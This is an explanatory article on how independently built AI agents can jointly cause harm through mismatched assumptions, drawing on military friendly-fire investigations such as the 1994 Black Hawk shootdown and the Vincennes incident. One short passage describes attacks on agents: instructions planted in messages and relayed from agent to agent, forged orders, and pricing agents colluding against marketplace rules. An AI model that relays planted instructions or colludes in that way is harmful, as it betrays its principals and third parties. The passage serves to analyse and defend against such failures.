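# Safety failures between independently built autonomous agents

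## How can agents that each work as intended cause harm together?

Autonomous agents are systems that observe their surroundings, decide what to do and act towards a goal without a person directing each step. When organisations build agents separately and those agents then have to work together, the agents can jointly cause harm even though each does what its builders intended.

Most of these agents are large language models, the kind of program behind chatbots, connected to software that lets them use tools such as a database, a mailbox or an ordering system. The model proposes a step, the software carries it out and returns the result, and the cycle repeats until the task ends. An agent's principal is the person or organisation it acts for. A clinic can be the principal of an agent that buys supplies, and a wholesaler the principal of one that takes orders.

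Two agents meet at an interface, the point where they exchange messages or act on the same thing. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a study for Australia's industry department, counts both a written request and a shared file system as links between agents, because in both cases what one agent does can depend on what the other did.

Agents that exchange messages usually follow a protocol, a set of agreed rules for the form, order and delivery of messages. The protocol's schema defines which fields a message has and what type of value each field holds. A schema for purchase orders might require an item code, a whole number for the quantity, and a date and time in a field named "deadline". Software can check a message against the schema and reject it if a field is missing or holds the wrong type of value.

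Reid and colleagues describe a chatbot that passes an employee's travel request to a booking agent in plain text and leaves out the departure airport. The booking agent assumes the traveler is an executive leaving from head office and buys a business-class ticket from the wrong city. If the request had to follow a schema with a required airport field, the booking would stop until someone filled it in.

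### A valid message with two meanings

A schema catches empty fields but is much less help when both agents fill in a field and use it differently. Reid and colleagues point out that a field labelled "deadline" or "authorised" can have one operational meaning for the sender and another for the receiver, a problem called semantic divergence.

In a hypothetical case, a dialysis clinic's purchasing agent orders fluid from a wholesaler's agent and enters Thursday at 17:00 in the deadline field. The clinic's agent uses that field for the time by which goods must arrive, but the wholesaler's agent uses it for the time by which they must leave the warehouse. The wholesaler's agent confirms that it can meet the deadline, accepts the order, and books the cheapest van, which leaves on Thursday at 16:00. The clinic's agent then marks Friday's treatments as covered and releases the reserve stock to another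 clinic. Delivery takes two days, so the fluid arrives on Saturday and the clinic has none for Friday's patients.

Every message in this exchange was valid. The wholesaler's agent met the deadline as its principal defined it, and the clinic's agent ordered in good time by its own definition. But each relied on a hidden assumption about the other that no message stated or checked. The safety constraint, that the clinic never runs out of fluid on a treatment day, applied to the two agents together, and neither company's tests would have covered it. The wholesaler would measure how many orders leave on time, the clinic would measure how early its agent places them, and both would get good scores.

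The mismatch can also go unnoticed for a long time. If the deadline is *D* and delivery takes *t*, the wholesaler promises that goods will leave by *D*, and so arrive by *D* + *t*, while the clinic expects them to arrive by *D*. Both readings are satisfied whenever the van leaves by *D* − *t*, here Tuesday at 17:00. If the wholesaler normally ships on the day of the order, months can pass before a busy week delays shipping enough to make a delivery late. A long record of successful orders is therefore weak evidence that the two agents mean the same thing. *Verifiable Semantics for Agent-to-Agent Communication* (2026), which proposes a way to test whether agents use terms alike, describes the risks of such mismatches as invisible until something goes wrong.

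### Interface failures, faults, attacks and collusion

An interface failure is harm that arises from how agents' behaviours combine, rather than from a fault inside one of them. A rough test is to compare each agent's conduct with its principal's specification. If the wholesaler's agent had booked a van for the following Thursday by mistake, it would have broken the wholesaler's rules, and the wholesaler could have found and fixed the fault on its own. In the dialysis case, both agents follow their specifications, so neither company finds anything to fix by looking only at its own side.

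In a deliberate attack, by contrast, somebody intends the harm. An attacker might forge an order, or plant instructions in a message that each agent then passes on to the next. Reid and colleagues call the second method infection. In collusion, the agents' behaviours fit together, but at someone else's expense. For example, pricing agents for two wholesalers might settle on a high price that the marketplace's rules forbid, perhaps without exchanging a message about it.

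Real cases often mix these. The booking agent in the travel example received an incomplete request, which is an interface problem, but it also guessed when it could have asked, which many engineers would call a fault. Accidental ambiguity can also help an attacker. OWASP, a software security organisation that Reid and colleagues cite, lists diverging meanings as a weakness that a hostile agent could exploit. For example, if "authorised" meant "a manager has approved this" at one company and "the card number is genuine" at another, a fraudulent buyer who knew this could take advantage of the difference.

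A fair objection to this category is that the wholesaler's specification was faulty all along, because a competent designer would have seen that "deadline" is ambiguous. That may be true, but the wholesaler can say the same of the clinic. The dispute is then about what the designers should have foreseen about each other rather than what the agents did. The term is worth keeping because two organisations then have to agree on a repair.

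### Delivery, form and meaning

*Beyond Message Passing* (Yuan, Lyu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 18 agent protocols, divides communication into three layers, by analogy with human conversation. The communication layer covers whether the bytes arrive complete, in order and safe from tampering. The syntactic layer covers the form of messages, including schemas and standard error messages. The semantic layer covers whether both sides interpret a request in the same way, and what they do when its meaning is unclear.

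One example is an instruction to book a flight to Springfield. A human travel agent would ask whether the customer means Illinois or Massachusetts. Two programs can transmit and parse the instruction without error, but neither step prompts them to ask which Springfield the customer means.

Success at the first two layers cannot establish success at the third. A delivery check compares what arrived with what the sender sent, and a schema check compares the message with a list of fields and types. Neither check covers what the receiver will do next. Imagine two wholesalers that use identical software to receive and validate orders, but one takes "deadline" to mean when the order must arrive and the other takes it to mean when the order must be dispatched. The clinic's order passes every check at both, so the checks cannot reveal which wholesaler the clinic has reached.

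Better schemas narrow the gap. A field named "arrival_deadline" would have saved the dialysis patients, and Yuan and colleagues recommend that messages specify units, time zones and the conditions that must hold once a task is complete. Each addition lets software check an assumption that was previously hidden, but only if somebody thought to include it. "Arrival" might still mean the loading dock to one company and the treatment room to another. People handle such ambiguity by asking, confirming and correcting as they go. Protocols, including the two best known, the Model Context Protocol (MCP) and Agent2Agent (A2A), differ in how much they support this.

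### Why friendly fire is useful evidence

There are still few well-documented failures between AI agents of different organisations. Reid and colleagues consulted companies in mid-2026 and found that few were deliberately building systems of connected agents. They also expect companies to keep many failures private to protect their reputations.

Armed forces have a longer record of such failures. Friendly fire, or fratricide, is an attack by a force on its own side or its allies, as when American fighters shot down two US Army Black Hawk helicopters in 1994. The "agents" in these events are crews together with their sensors, computers and weapons, so the findings partly reflect human judgement and need checking before they are applied to language models. The cases are valuable because the parties want the same outcome. A conflict of interest is always a possible explanation when two companies'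 agents fail together, but it can largely be ruled out between two units of one force, which leaves problems of coordination, information and assumptions. Official bodies have also reconstructed many of these events in detail, using recordings, equipment and witnesses that outsiders can rarely access after a commercial failure.

The Office of Technology Assessment's *Who Goes There* (1993), a study for the US Congress, reports that investigation usually shows friendly fire to be the last in a chain of mistakes. US Army figures for 58 direct-fire incidents from the Second World War, Korea and Vietnam attribute 45 per cent to poor coordination, 26 per cent to misidentification, 19 per cent to inexperience and the rest to unknown factors. The study's chapter *Avoiding Fratricide* finds that very few incidents come from mechanical malfunction alone, because almost always someone decided to fire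 and the weapon went where its crew aimed it.

Those percentages need careful reading, because naming a single cause for each incident is partly a choice by whoever fills in the form. If a chain of errors leads to an attack, breaking any one link prevents it, so two remedies can each prevent 75 per cent of incidents. In a computer simulation of land combat reported in the same chapter, friendly fire disappeared if units knew exactly where everyone was, and also if they could identify every target perfectly.

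Records of friendly fire are also incomplete. According to the chapter, the poor communication and navigation that led to friendly fire in the Second World War could also hide it, so that neither shooter nor victim ever knew. In the 1991 Gulf War, American tank shells left traces of uranium on whatever they hit, which made mistakes hard to overlook, and friendly fire was found to have killed 35 of the 148 Americans who died in combat. Some of the apparent increase over earlier wars came from better detection.

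### Tracks, data links and identification

Three pieces of equipment recur in these investigations, and each has a counterpart in the exchanges of AI agents.

A single radar echo shows only that something is at a certain place at a certain moment. Software links successive echoes that seem to come from the same object into a track, which records the object's position, heading, speed, identifying number and usually a label such as "friendly" or "unknown". With every sweep of the radar, the software has to decide whether a new echo continues an existing track or starts another. *Avoiding Fratricide of Air and Sea Targets*, the study's chapter on aircraft and ships, gives the example of an aircraft that a surveillance radar has followed since it took off from an enemy airfield. If the aircraft flies behind a mountain, or so close to another aircraft that the radar detects only one object, the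 track may break. When a separate echo appears again, the radar can no longer show where the aircraft came from, which was the best evidence of whose it is.

A tactical data link is a radio network that lets military computers share tracks. On the older system known as Link 11, according to the Federation of American Scientists (FAS), one unit transmits its track data and all the others receive the data and match it against their own, so that each builds up a picture of the whole force's situation. Link 16 does similar work with encryption and resistance to jamming. Of the three layers, a data link handles delivery and form. Each receiving computer has to judge which tracks match, and a mistake can leave one aircraft with two tracks or merge two aircraft into one. The receiver also can't tell from the label "hostile" alone whether someone saw the aircraft's markings or merely failed to get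 an answer from it.

Operators use identification friend or foe (IFF) systems to query a target by radio. An interrogator, mounted with the radar antenna so that both point the same way, sends a coded signal towards the target. If the target has a working transponder, it replies automatically, and the operator's screen shows the reply beside the radar echo. In the Mark XII system, which American forces used at the time of the study, the simplest queries consist of two pulses, and the gap between them determines what information is requested. For example, a gap of 8 microseconds requests the aircraft's identity, and a gap of 21 microseconds requests its altitude. Civil airliners also use these two queries. The basic reply has twelve time slots, each with or without a pulse, which allows 4,096 different replies. A further military mode, Mode 4, encrypts the query, and a transponder ignores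 any query it cannot validate. Mark XII is a protocol that many different devices implement.

The right reply in the encrypted mode is good evidence that the aircraft is friendly, but silence is much harder to interpret. A silent aircraft may be hostile, or it may be a neutral airliner, a friend with a broken transponder, or an ally without the system, which many American allies lacked. The codes change regularly, and in the Mark XII this meant setting the transponder by hand from printed keys, so a friendly aircraft with the wrong key could fail to reply without its crew knowing. Experienced pilots also told the Office of Technology Assessment that in Vietnam they switched their transponders off on entering enemy airspace, because they feared that any interrogation signal, even a friendly one, would trigger a reply and give away their position. This was a sensible precaution for the pilots,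 but it made it unsafe for others to assume that a silent aircraft was hostile.

The chance that a silent aircraft is hostile also depends on the mix of friendly and hostile aircraft in the area. Suppose, for illustration, that there are 190 friendly and 10 hostile aircraft, that one friendly aircraft in ten fails to answer, and that no hostile aircraft answers correctly. Then 19 friendly and 10 hostile aircraft would be unidentified, and a battery that fired at one of them at random would hit a friendly aircraft about two times in three. The study likewise notes that in wars where one side dominates the air, an unidentified aircraft picked at random is probably friendly.

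IFF therefore sorts targets into friends and unknowns. How a unit treats the unknowns depends on its rules of engagement, the standing instructions on when to fire, which vary with what the unit has to lose. During hostilities, a US Navy carrier group treated an approaching aircraft as hostile unless it could show that it was friendly or at least no threat, because one attacker getting through could cripple the ship. Fighters defending a wide area, with more layers of defence behind them, assumed that an unknown aircraft might be friendly until they had positive evidence that it was not. Two units of the same force could therefore query the same aircraft and get no reply, and one would prepare to fire while the other held back.

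## What did investigators find in the 1994 Black Hawk shootdown?

On 14 April 1994, two US Air Force F-15 fighters shot down two US Army Black Hawk helicopters over northern Iraq, killing all 26 people on board. The weather was clear, the pilots were experienced, and the same radar aircraft was responsible for both flights.

The aircraft belonged to Operation Provide Comfort, in which the United States and 12 other countries protected Kurds in northern Iraq after the 1991 Gulf War. Fighters kept Iraqi aircraft out of a no-fly zone north of the 36th parallel, while Army helicopters carried people and supplies. An airborne warning and control system (AWACS) aircraft monitored the zone by radar from Turkish airspace. On board, an en route controller handled aircraft flying to and from the zone, a zone controller handled aircraft inside it, and a senior director supervised both. An airborne command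 officer, also on board, had authority to call off an attack.

An Air Force accident board took testimony from 137 witnesses and reported within six weeks. The General Accounting Office (GAO), which audits the US government for Congress, later reviewed the board's work in *Operation Provide Comfort* (1997), for which it interviewed more than 160 people. The safety engineer Nancy Leveson's detailed reconstruction in *Engineering a Safer World* (2011) draws on both investigations and on two books about the shootdown.

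### The sequence of events

The helicopter crews entered the zone about an hour before the fighters, checked in with the AWACS and landed at Zakhu, just inside Iraq. Half an hour later they radioed that they were leaving Zakhu for Irbil, a town deep in the zone, using the code names "Whiskey" and "Lima". When they flew into a mountain valley, the helicopters' radar and IFF returns faded. The AWACS computer kept moving their track across the screens at its last known speed and heading, but the letter H that marked it as a helicopter disappeared.

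The surveillance officer placed an arrow on the senior director's screen at the helicopters' last known position. The senior director did not respond, and the arrow disappeared after 60 seconds. The F-15s entered the zone at 10:20 local time. A minute later, the en route controller deleted the helicopters' track, which was the last sign on the screens that they were in the zone.

One minute after that, the lead F-15 pilot detected a slow, low-flying contact. He queried it in Mode I, the general IFF mode, and got no valid reply. When he reported the contact, the zone controller answered "clean there", meaning the AWACS had no radar return at that spot. The pilot then tried the encrypted Mode IV. His display showed the right reply for about a second, but not for the next four or five seconds. After his second report, a controller answered "hits there", meaning the AWACS now had returns. A controller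 who had recognised the returns as friendly would have said "paint there". The helicopters' IFF replies were reaching the AWACS by then, but nobody told the pilots that the contact might be friendly.

The lead pilot flew past at more than 500 miles an hour, about 1,000 feet to one side and 300 feet above. He checked a booklet of silhouettes and decided he had seen Hinds, Russian helicopters that Iraq flew. He asked his wingman to confirm, and the wingman answered "tally two". The lead pilot told the AWACS crew he was engaging and fired at the rear helicopter, and the wingman fired at the other. About seven minutes had passed since the first radar contact.

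### What each side assumed

The operation used two Mode I codes, 42 outside the zone and 52 inside. The fighter pilots switched to 52 on their way in and expected any friendly aircraft there to have done the same. The helicopter crews kept 42, apparently unaware that the zone had its own code. Other Black Hawk pilots told the GAO that they also routinely kept 42 inside the zone and that nobody had advised them it was wrong.

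The helicopters also stayed on the en route radio frequency while the fighters changed to a separate one for the zone, so the helicopter crews could not hear the fighter pilots discussing them. The operation's commander testified that staff had presented this arrangement to him as a safety measure, according to Leveson, Allen and Storey in *The Analysis of a Friendly Fire Accident using a Systems Model* (2002). They used separate frequencies because the F-15s had HAVE QUICK II, an anti-jamming system that changes frequency many times a second, and the helicopters could not follow it. One helicopter carried an older, incompatible version. The other had the right version, but the air staff had refused to supply the codes to synchronise it because some other Army helicopters lacked the system.

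Standing orders required F-15 pilots to switch to ordinary radio when certain less well-equipped aircraft were in the zone, but the list of those aircraft omitted Black Hawks. Moving the helicopters to the zone frequency would therefore not have helped unless the Air Force also changed its list. The helicopter crews relied on the AWACS to track them. Six months before the shootdown, helicopter pilots had complained that fighters kept locking their radars onto them and had asked for a way to talk to the fighters, but new radios came only after the shootdown.

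A third mismatch concerned who could enter the zone before the fighters. Standing orders barred allied aircraft from the zone until fighters had searched it, so the F-15 pilots assumed they were the first to arrive and that any aircraft they met was not allied. Commanders had exempted the helicopters because the crews flew to Zakhu so often. The crews relied on this exemption, but nobody had told the fighter pilots about it.

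The day's flight schedule could have exposed the difference. It listed the helicopters' call signs and general route, but gave their departure times as "as required". This was accurate for the Army, whose missions changed with daily needs. A fighter pilot could not tell from the entry whether the helicopters would be in the zone at 10:20 or at all, but a schema that allowed any text in the time field would have accepted it. The summary sheet that pilots strapped to their knees omitted the helicopters and listed the F-15s as the first flight of the day.

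The two fighter pilots understood the words "tally two" differently. The leader had asked for confirmation of two Hinds and took the reply as agreement. The wingman later said he had meant only that he saw two helicopters. The pilots also disagreed about the order of the calls. The wingman testified that the leader had already announced "engaged" to the AWACS before he replied, so identification was no longer in question. The accident board accepted the leader's understanding of the reply as reasonable, but a later hearing found the wingman's order of events more likely. The wingman changed his account, saying in April that he could not identify the helicopters as Hinds and six months later that he could.

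Fighter crews kept radio talk to a minimum because an extra question could distract a busy pilot, but this made such misunderstandings more likely. Even the word "engaged" meant different things to different people. To the lead pilot, it meant that he was attacking, while the airborne command officer, who had flown in a different type of aircraft, testified that he took it to mean the pilots were going down for a closer look.

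### Leveson's accident model

In *A New Accident Model for Engineering Safer Systems*, Leveson proposed a model in which accidents happen when the people and equipment in charge of a process fail to enforce a safety constraint. This can happen even when every part works as designed. For example, if someone installs a thermostat's sensor in the wrong room, the heating can make the house dangerously hot. Investigators often explain an accident as a chain of events that starts with a broken part or a mistake. Leveson offered her model as an alternative, to learn about all the factors involved instead of assigning blame.

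The analyst first states the constraint, here that weapons must not be fired at friendly aircraft. The analyst then maps the hierarchy of controllers, meaning everyone who directs the level below. Here it ran from the pilots up through the AWACS crew and the Army and Air Force headquarters to the operation's commander and his superiors. At each level, the analyst asks which instructions were wrong or missing, and why. The controller may have followed a bad procedure, misunderstood the situation, coordinated poorly with other controllers, or lacked feedback about what was happening.

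The pilots' main problem was that briefings, the schedule and radio checks had all led them to believe that no friendly helicopters were in the zone. The AWACS crew should have corrected this, but had no written procedure for handling helicopters there. Surveillance staff said that they were responsible for aircraft south of the 36th parallel and the controllers for those to the north. The controllers thought that surveillance had to identify unknown aircraft everywhere, as Air Force regulations required.

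Deleting the helicopters' track was a reasonable step by one controller that could mislead another. The senior director said at his court martial that the crew had assumed the helicopters had landed. The AWACS was also sending its display to commanders on the ground, and the crew did not want to show them a position that might be wrong. But a screen without a symbol looks the same whether the zone is empty or the crew has lost track of an aircraft in it.

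The operation's commander thought coordination was working because of his own experience. He rode in the helicopters as a passenger and believed the AWACS was following them properly. He also flew with an F-16 squadron, whose briefings included the helicopters' schedule. He did not know that the squadron's leader had made a special effort to get it, because F-16s sometimes flew low enough to meet helicopters. The F-15 squadron, which had no such reason to get the schedule, did not have it. According to Leveson and colleagues, a 1991 reorganisation had also removed the person who handled communication between the Army and Air Force sides, and nobody took over the work.

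The model explains well how people who follow their own procedures can together cause a disaster, but it is less helpful for deciding which problem mattered most. An Air Force official counted more than 130 separate mistakes in the case, and analysts who look for failed controls at every level will tend to find them. Leveson also applied the model after the outcome was known, so the case supports using it to organise evidence but does not test whether it can find such problems in advance.

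### How practice drifted from the rules

Scott Snook, an Army officer and organisational researcher who had been a victim of friendly fire, studied the shootdown in his book *Friendly Fire*. He attributes it mainly to what he calls practical drift, in which people's actions slowly move away from written procedures.

Under the formal procedure, the AWACS en route controller handed each aircraft over to the zone controller at the boundary, but crews had stopped doing this for helicopters. Leveson and colleagues think the likely reason was efficiency, because helicopters usually stayed near the boundary for a short time and two handovers seemed wasteful. This worked until the Black Hawks set off for Irbil. The en route controller did not know which town "Lima" meant, did not look it up, and thought the helicopters were still near the edge of the zone. The zone controller, who had been qualified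 for only two months, did not know about them.

By then the operation had run for more than 1,000 days and 50,000 flight hours without a major accident. As with the clinic and wholesaler, that record was weak evidence that the parties' assumptions matched.

The operation's leaders had expected some drift, so two instructors who knew local practice flew with each new AWACS crew on its first mission. This crew flew its first mission on 14 April, but one instructor was taking a break in the galley and the other had gone to the rest area, where he read and napped.

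Snook and Leveson disagree about the effect of a change in the controllers' seating. A radar console had failed that morning, and the en route controller had moved to a seat away from the zone controller. Snook thinks this broke the communication between them. In *Engineering a Safer World*, Leveson disputes this because controllers did not normally hand over helicopters even when they sat side by side. The en route controller also did not know the helicopters' true position, so he could not have passed it on. Leveson's objection is persuasive on the formal handover, but a controller in the next seat might still have mentioned the helicopters in passing.

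### The missing electronic reply

Relying on an analysis by an Air Force task force, the GAO found that the accident board's president was mistaken in concluding that the F-15s received no Mode I reply because the helicopters were using the wrong code. His explanation would have made the two-code system a simple and fatal interface failure. But in two of the queries the lead pilot described, his settings should have displayed any Mode I or Mode II reply, whatever its code, and the AWACS was receiving both types from the helicopters at the time.

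In Mode II, each aircraft transmits its own assigned code, and the helicopters were transmitting theirs correctly. According to the GAO, standing orders listed Modes II and IV as the main ways to identify friendly aircraft in the zone, but the lead pilot's preflight briefing specified Modes I and IV. *Engineering a Safer World* reports that the orders listed Modes I and IV, so it is unclear whether the pilot departed from the orders.

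The Mode IV failure remains unexplained. On the day of the shootdown, the lead pilot said that his first query had produced a positive Mode IV reply. Nine days later, he told the board that the reply had lasted only a second and attributed it to an equipment anomaly. If the reply was genuine, it was better evidence of the helicopters' identity than the lack of a reply afterward.

Tests found no fault in the leader's equipment. The wingman's equipment could not display Mode IV signals from a test set, although laboratories later found nothing that would have affected its performance. The crash had destroyed one helicopter's transponder. The other transponder had been switched on, but examiners could not tell whether it was fully working.

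The board president's opinion, which the GAO reprinted, lists several possible causes. The pilots may have selected the wrong mode, their equipment may have misread the signals, or ground crews may have loaded the helicopters' codes incorrectly. The two helicopters' replies may also have garbled each other, or mountains may have blocked them. The commander of the US Army in Europe objected that nothing in the board's evidence supported the suggestion about loading. Garbled replies from two working transponders would be an interface failure, a wrongly set switch an individual error, and a defective interrogator an ordinary fault.

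### How much was individual error?

In 1994, The Independent described the board's findings as a series of blunders, all "human error". The GAO thought the board had, if anything, looked too little at the F-15 pilots' conduct.

Standing orders required pilots to report any intercept of an unidentified aircraft to the airborne command officer, to give commanders time to check, but the pilots spoke only to the controllers. The board's legal adviser said the board gave this omission little weight because the command officer had overheard the exchange without intervening. The command officer testified that he had expected the pilots to ask for guidance before firing and was surprised by how quickly they fired.

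About a week before the shootdown, F-15 pilots initially ignored a command officer's instructions to break off an intercept. At a meeting a few days before the shootdown, the director of air operations told the F-15 representative that the command officer's word was final. The board did not know about this order. The GAO could not establish whether the wingman, who commanded the squadron, was at the meeting, but officials said the incident and the order were well known among the fighter crews. This evidence weakens any claim that the pilots and the command officer merely had different understandings of who decided.

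Several officials also saw no need to hurry. The helicopters were flying away from the Kurdish security zone and posed no threat to the fighters. The mission director said that the F-15s could have returned to Turkish airspace, refuelled and still caught them before they left the no-fly zone. The operation's commander suspected rivalry with the F-16 pilots, because F-16s were due 10 to 15 minutes later and an F-16 had made the operation's only previous shootdown. But his view of the pilots' motives is weak evidence, partly because the Air Force had disciplined him over the same events.

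The pilots had some defence. The leader told the GAO that he had feared ground fire, the terrain and a possible threat from other aircraft. In the pilots' most recent recognition training, only 5 per cent of the slides showed helicopters, and none of their pictures of Black Hawks included the external fuel tanks that made these two resemble Hinds. When test pilots repeated the passes, they could not identify the Black Hawks or see the American flags on them. Poor training may explain the misidentification, but the test also indicates that the passes were too brief for the pilots to be confident in any identification. The wingman admitted to the GAO, "We should have taken another pass".

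It is harder to judge whether the pilots broke the rules of engagement, because those rules were secret. The board's president wrote that the leader had acted within them, but *Engineering a Safer World* lists several apparent violations. The pilots' accounts also changed over time, and they gave much of their testimony under threat of prosecution.

The earlier test for an interface failure, which compares each party's conduct with its own instructions, gives a mixed result. The helicopter crews followed the guidance they had received on the fighter sweep and the radio frequency. The F-15 pilots had good reason to expect an empty zone, and they had no instruction to change radio mode. But they did not report as ordered or properly identify their target. The AWACS crew had friendly replies on its screens but did not warn the pilots, so it failed at its own job, even if the division of that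 job was unclear.

The mismatches between the Army and the Air Force explain why the pilots did not know about the helicopters, and individual errors largely explain why the final checks did not save them. Any percentage split between these causes would be arbitrary, since either a schedule with times or a slower second pass could have prevented the attack. The GAO found it hard to predict whether a direct call to the command officer would have changed the outcome. More careful pilots might well have held their fire, but they and the pilots after them would still have flown into the zone without knowing who was there.

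The military investigated 14 officers. Only the AWACS senior director faced a court-martial, which acquitted him. Both pilots received letters of reprimand, and the Air Force later disqualified them from flying duties for three years. The Defense Department refused to let the GAO interview the officers who had run the disciplinary process.

### What changed afterwards

Many of the corrections directly addressed the mismatches. Starting the next day, commanders put helicopter flight times on the daily schedule, tightened the rules for attacking Iraqi helicopters and began placing compatible radios on Black Hawk flights. They told helicopter crews to use the zone's IFF code and monitor its radio frequency, and told fighter pilots to stay on ordinary radio until the new equipment was in place. Every aircrew had to confirm by voice that its Mode IV worked before entering the zone. Helicopter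 crews also had to contact the AWACS at least every 20 minutes in flight, so that the AWACS crew would act on a lost signal instead of deleting the helicopter's symbol.

Other measures addressed individual performance. The Air Force retrained and recertified all its AWACS crews by October 1994 and improved its aircraft recognition training. Ground crews painted white stripes on the rotor blades to make the helicopters easier to recognise from above. An F-15 pilot also joined the operation's headquarters staff. The operation's commander had requested one before the shootdown, without success.

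The Defense Department and the Air Force made hundreds of changes, many at about the same time, so it is impossible to say how much each one helped. The first round of review did not find everything. An assessment team made more than 40 recommendations in mid-1994, and a second team that examined the operation in October 1995 made another 166.

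## Why have networked air defences attacked friendly and civilian aircraft?

In the Black Hawk case, people passed on most of the crucial information in schedules, briefings and radio calls. Modern air defences exchange much of such information automatically. Computers on separate ships and missile batteries share, match and label tracks, and in some modes they launch missiles. Official investigators have reconstructed how such networks contributed to attacks on the wrong aircraft by the cruiser USS Vincennes in 1988, Patriot missile batteries in 2003 and the cruiser USS Gettysburg in 2024.

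The reported causes fall into three groups: component faults (such as a failed transponder), interface failures, and human decisions, which here means choices or omissions by people who had the information to do better.

### One track number for two aircraft

On 3 July 1988, the US Navy cruiser Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655, an airliner on a scheduled flight from Bandar Abbas in Iran to Dubai, killing all 290 people on board. The ship was fighting Iranian gunboats at the time. Its combat system, Aegis, can track several hundred contacts at once, and was exchanging tracks with nearby ships over a data link called Link 11.

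Ships on the link refer to each aircraft by a four-digit track number. Each ship takes numbers from its own block so that two ships do not give the same number to different aircraft. *Systematic Analysis of Complex Dynamic Systems* (Dotterway, 1992), a thesis at the US Naval Postgraduate School, draws on the official investigation and interviews with the ship's captain, Will Rogers, to explain how this arrangement may have failed.

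At about 10:17, the Vincennes and the frigate USS Sides detected the airliner almost simultaneously. The Vincennes numbered it 4474, while the Sides gave it 4130, a number from the wrong block. The Sides then dropped off the link, rejoined and reported the same aircraft as 4131. Aegis automatically matched the two ships' tracks, kept 4131 and released 4474 for reuse, without alerting the operators.

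A few minutes later, the destroyer USS Spruance, in the Gulf of Oman, happened to assign the number 4474 to an American A-6 attack aircraft. The British ship HMS Manchester was joining the Vincennes's link and included the Spruance's track in its own reports. The number 4474 therefore reappeared in the Vincennes's system, now attached to the A-6, which was descending and accelerating more than 100 miles away.

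The airliner was about 20 nautical miles from the ship when Rogers had to decide whether to fire. He asked what 4474 was doing. According to his account, an operator typed the number into a keypad and got the A-6's data, so Rogers was told that the aircraft was descending at about 450 knots. *The Fog of War* (Cox, 2018), a history by the director of the Navy's history office, calls the report "true, but for the wrong aircraft". The airliner was climbing through 10,000 feet at 360 knots.

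If this account is right, the answer was a clear case of semantic divergence. Rogers used 4474 to mean the aircraft coming towards him, but in the computer it referred to the A-6. The operator could have avoided the problem by selecting the airliner's symbol on the screen, which would have identified the aircraft by position instead of number.

The ship's recordings support part of the account. At 10:22, someone on the Vincennes selected track 4474 for five seconds, and the system returned a contact 110 miles to the south-east at 448 knots, whereas the airliner was to the north-east. The recordings do not establish that Rogers heard these figures, and he had an obvious interest in an explanation that made his crew look less at fault.

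Rear Admiral William Fogarty, who led the official investigation, preferred a different explanation. Dotterway recounts that Fogarty's team could not reconcile the crew's reports of a descent with recordings of a steady climb. Navy medical experts suggested that stress had led crew members to distort what they saw to fit the attack they expected. The team also thought that someone might have called out ranges that others took for altitudes. This is plausible because the airliner was at about 11,000 to 13,000 feet as it closed from 16 miles to 10, so ranges read out without a unit would have sounded like reasonable but falling altitudes in thousands of feet. *The Vicennes incident*, a later study, treats the swapped track numbers as one possible explanation for the confusion.

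The crew had already made a separate mistake in identifying the aircraft. Bandar Abbas was both a civilian and a military airport. The identification supervisor selected the airliner on his console as it took off, but the area from which the console displayed IFF replies stayed over the airport for almost 90 seconds. Fogarty concluded that a military aircraft on the ground had probably replied in Mode II, a military mode, and that the supervisor had attributed the reply to the airliner. The crew then reported an Iranian F-14 fighter. A sailor checked the airline schedule but overlooked the flight, partly because, according to Cox, the room was dark, the schedule used another time zone and the airliner had left 27 minutes late.

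The captain of the Sides, David Carlson, correctly identified the aircraft. His ship's radar showed it climbing steadily, he detected none of the signals an F-14 would emit, and the aircraft did not react when he aimed his missile radar at it. But he assumed that the more advanced Vincennes had better information, so he kept his conclusion to himself. The regional commander approved the attack without a live data link, so he could not check what Rogers told him.

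The Vincennes also broadcast ten warnings on distress frequencies but none on the air traffic control frequencies. The airliner's pilot was busy talking to controllers, and nobody knows whether he heard the warnings or realised they were for him. The crew of the Vincennes saw his silence as further evidence of an attack.

The correct track number alone would therefore probably not have saved the airliner. Rogers told Dotterway that it was one piece of the puzzle. He endorsed a list of six factors in his decision, which included the gunfight, the unanswered warnings and having less than five minutes to decide, but not the reported descent.

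### Two Patriot losses in 2003

Patriot is a US Army missile system for ground-based air defence. During the invasion of Iraq, its task was to shoot down ballistic missiles, but crews could also fire in self-defence at anti-radiation missiles, which home in on radar signals. Patriot batteries shot down two friendly aircraft, killing three people.

The first was a Royal Air Force Tornado returning to base in Kuwait on 22 March. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the findings of a British board of inquiry. As the Tornado began its descent, its flight path matched the Patriot computer's criteria for an anti-radiation missile, and the symbol on the Patriot crew's screen showed one heading straight for them. The battery sent an encrypted IFF query and got no reply. The crew had about a minute to decide, and fired.

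The board thought the criteria were much too broad, because they covered anti-radiation missiles worldwide, not just those Iraq was known to have. Army training had taught crews to react quickly and trust the system, but had given them little practice in spotting false alarms. If this crew had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed.

The aircraft's IFF had also failed. Ground crew had tested the encrypted mode successfully before the engines started, but the board found no firm evidence that the aircraft answered any query during the mission. The most likely explanation was a loss of power that triggered no cockpit warning. The coalition had a procedure for aircraft with broken IFF, but aircrews could use it only if they knew their IFF had failed.

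The battery was working largely alone because its communications equipment was still on the way from the United States. It contacted its battalion headquarters by radio through a neighbouring battery, so the crew lacked the wider picture that might have shown a friendly aircraft with a faulty transponder. This isolation may also explain why the battery had not loaded the codes for Mode 1, an unencrypted IFF mode that all coalition aircraft used. The board counted the missing codes as a contributory factor, but loading them would not have saved the Tornado if the loss of power disabled its whole transponder.

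US Central Command (CENTCOM), the headquarters for American operations in the Middle East, gave a narrower account. According to *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004), its officials attributed the misidentification to the Tornado's transponder and found that the Patriot crew had followed its procedures. Caplin (2004), a British defence minister, told Parliament that no single cause was to blame. Each country had reason to emphasise the other's failings. The British board's longer list is more convincing, partly because it includes the RAF's own failings, such as the faulty transponder and misleading instructions to aircrews about flying without IFF.

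The second loss, a US Navy F/A-18, followed an attempt to make Patriot safer. In semi-automatic mode, Patriot fires only if an operator authorises it, while in automatic mode it fires unless an operator stops it. After the Tornado loss, commanders kept batteries in automatic mode but put the launchers on standby, so that someone could take a second look before the system fired. This account comes from *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017), by John Hawley, the engineering psychologist who led the Army's research into operator vigilance after the losses.

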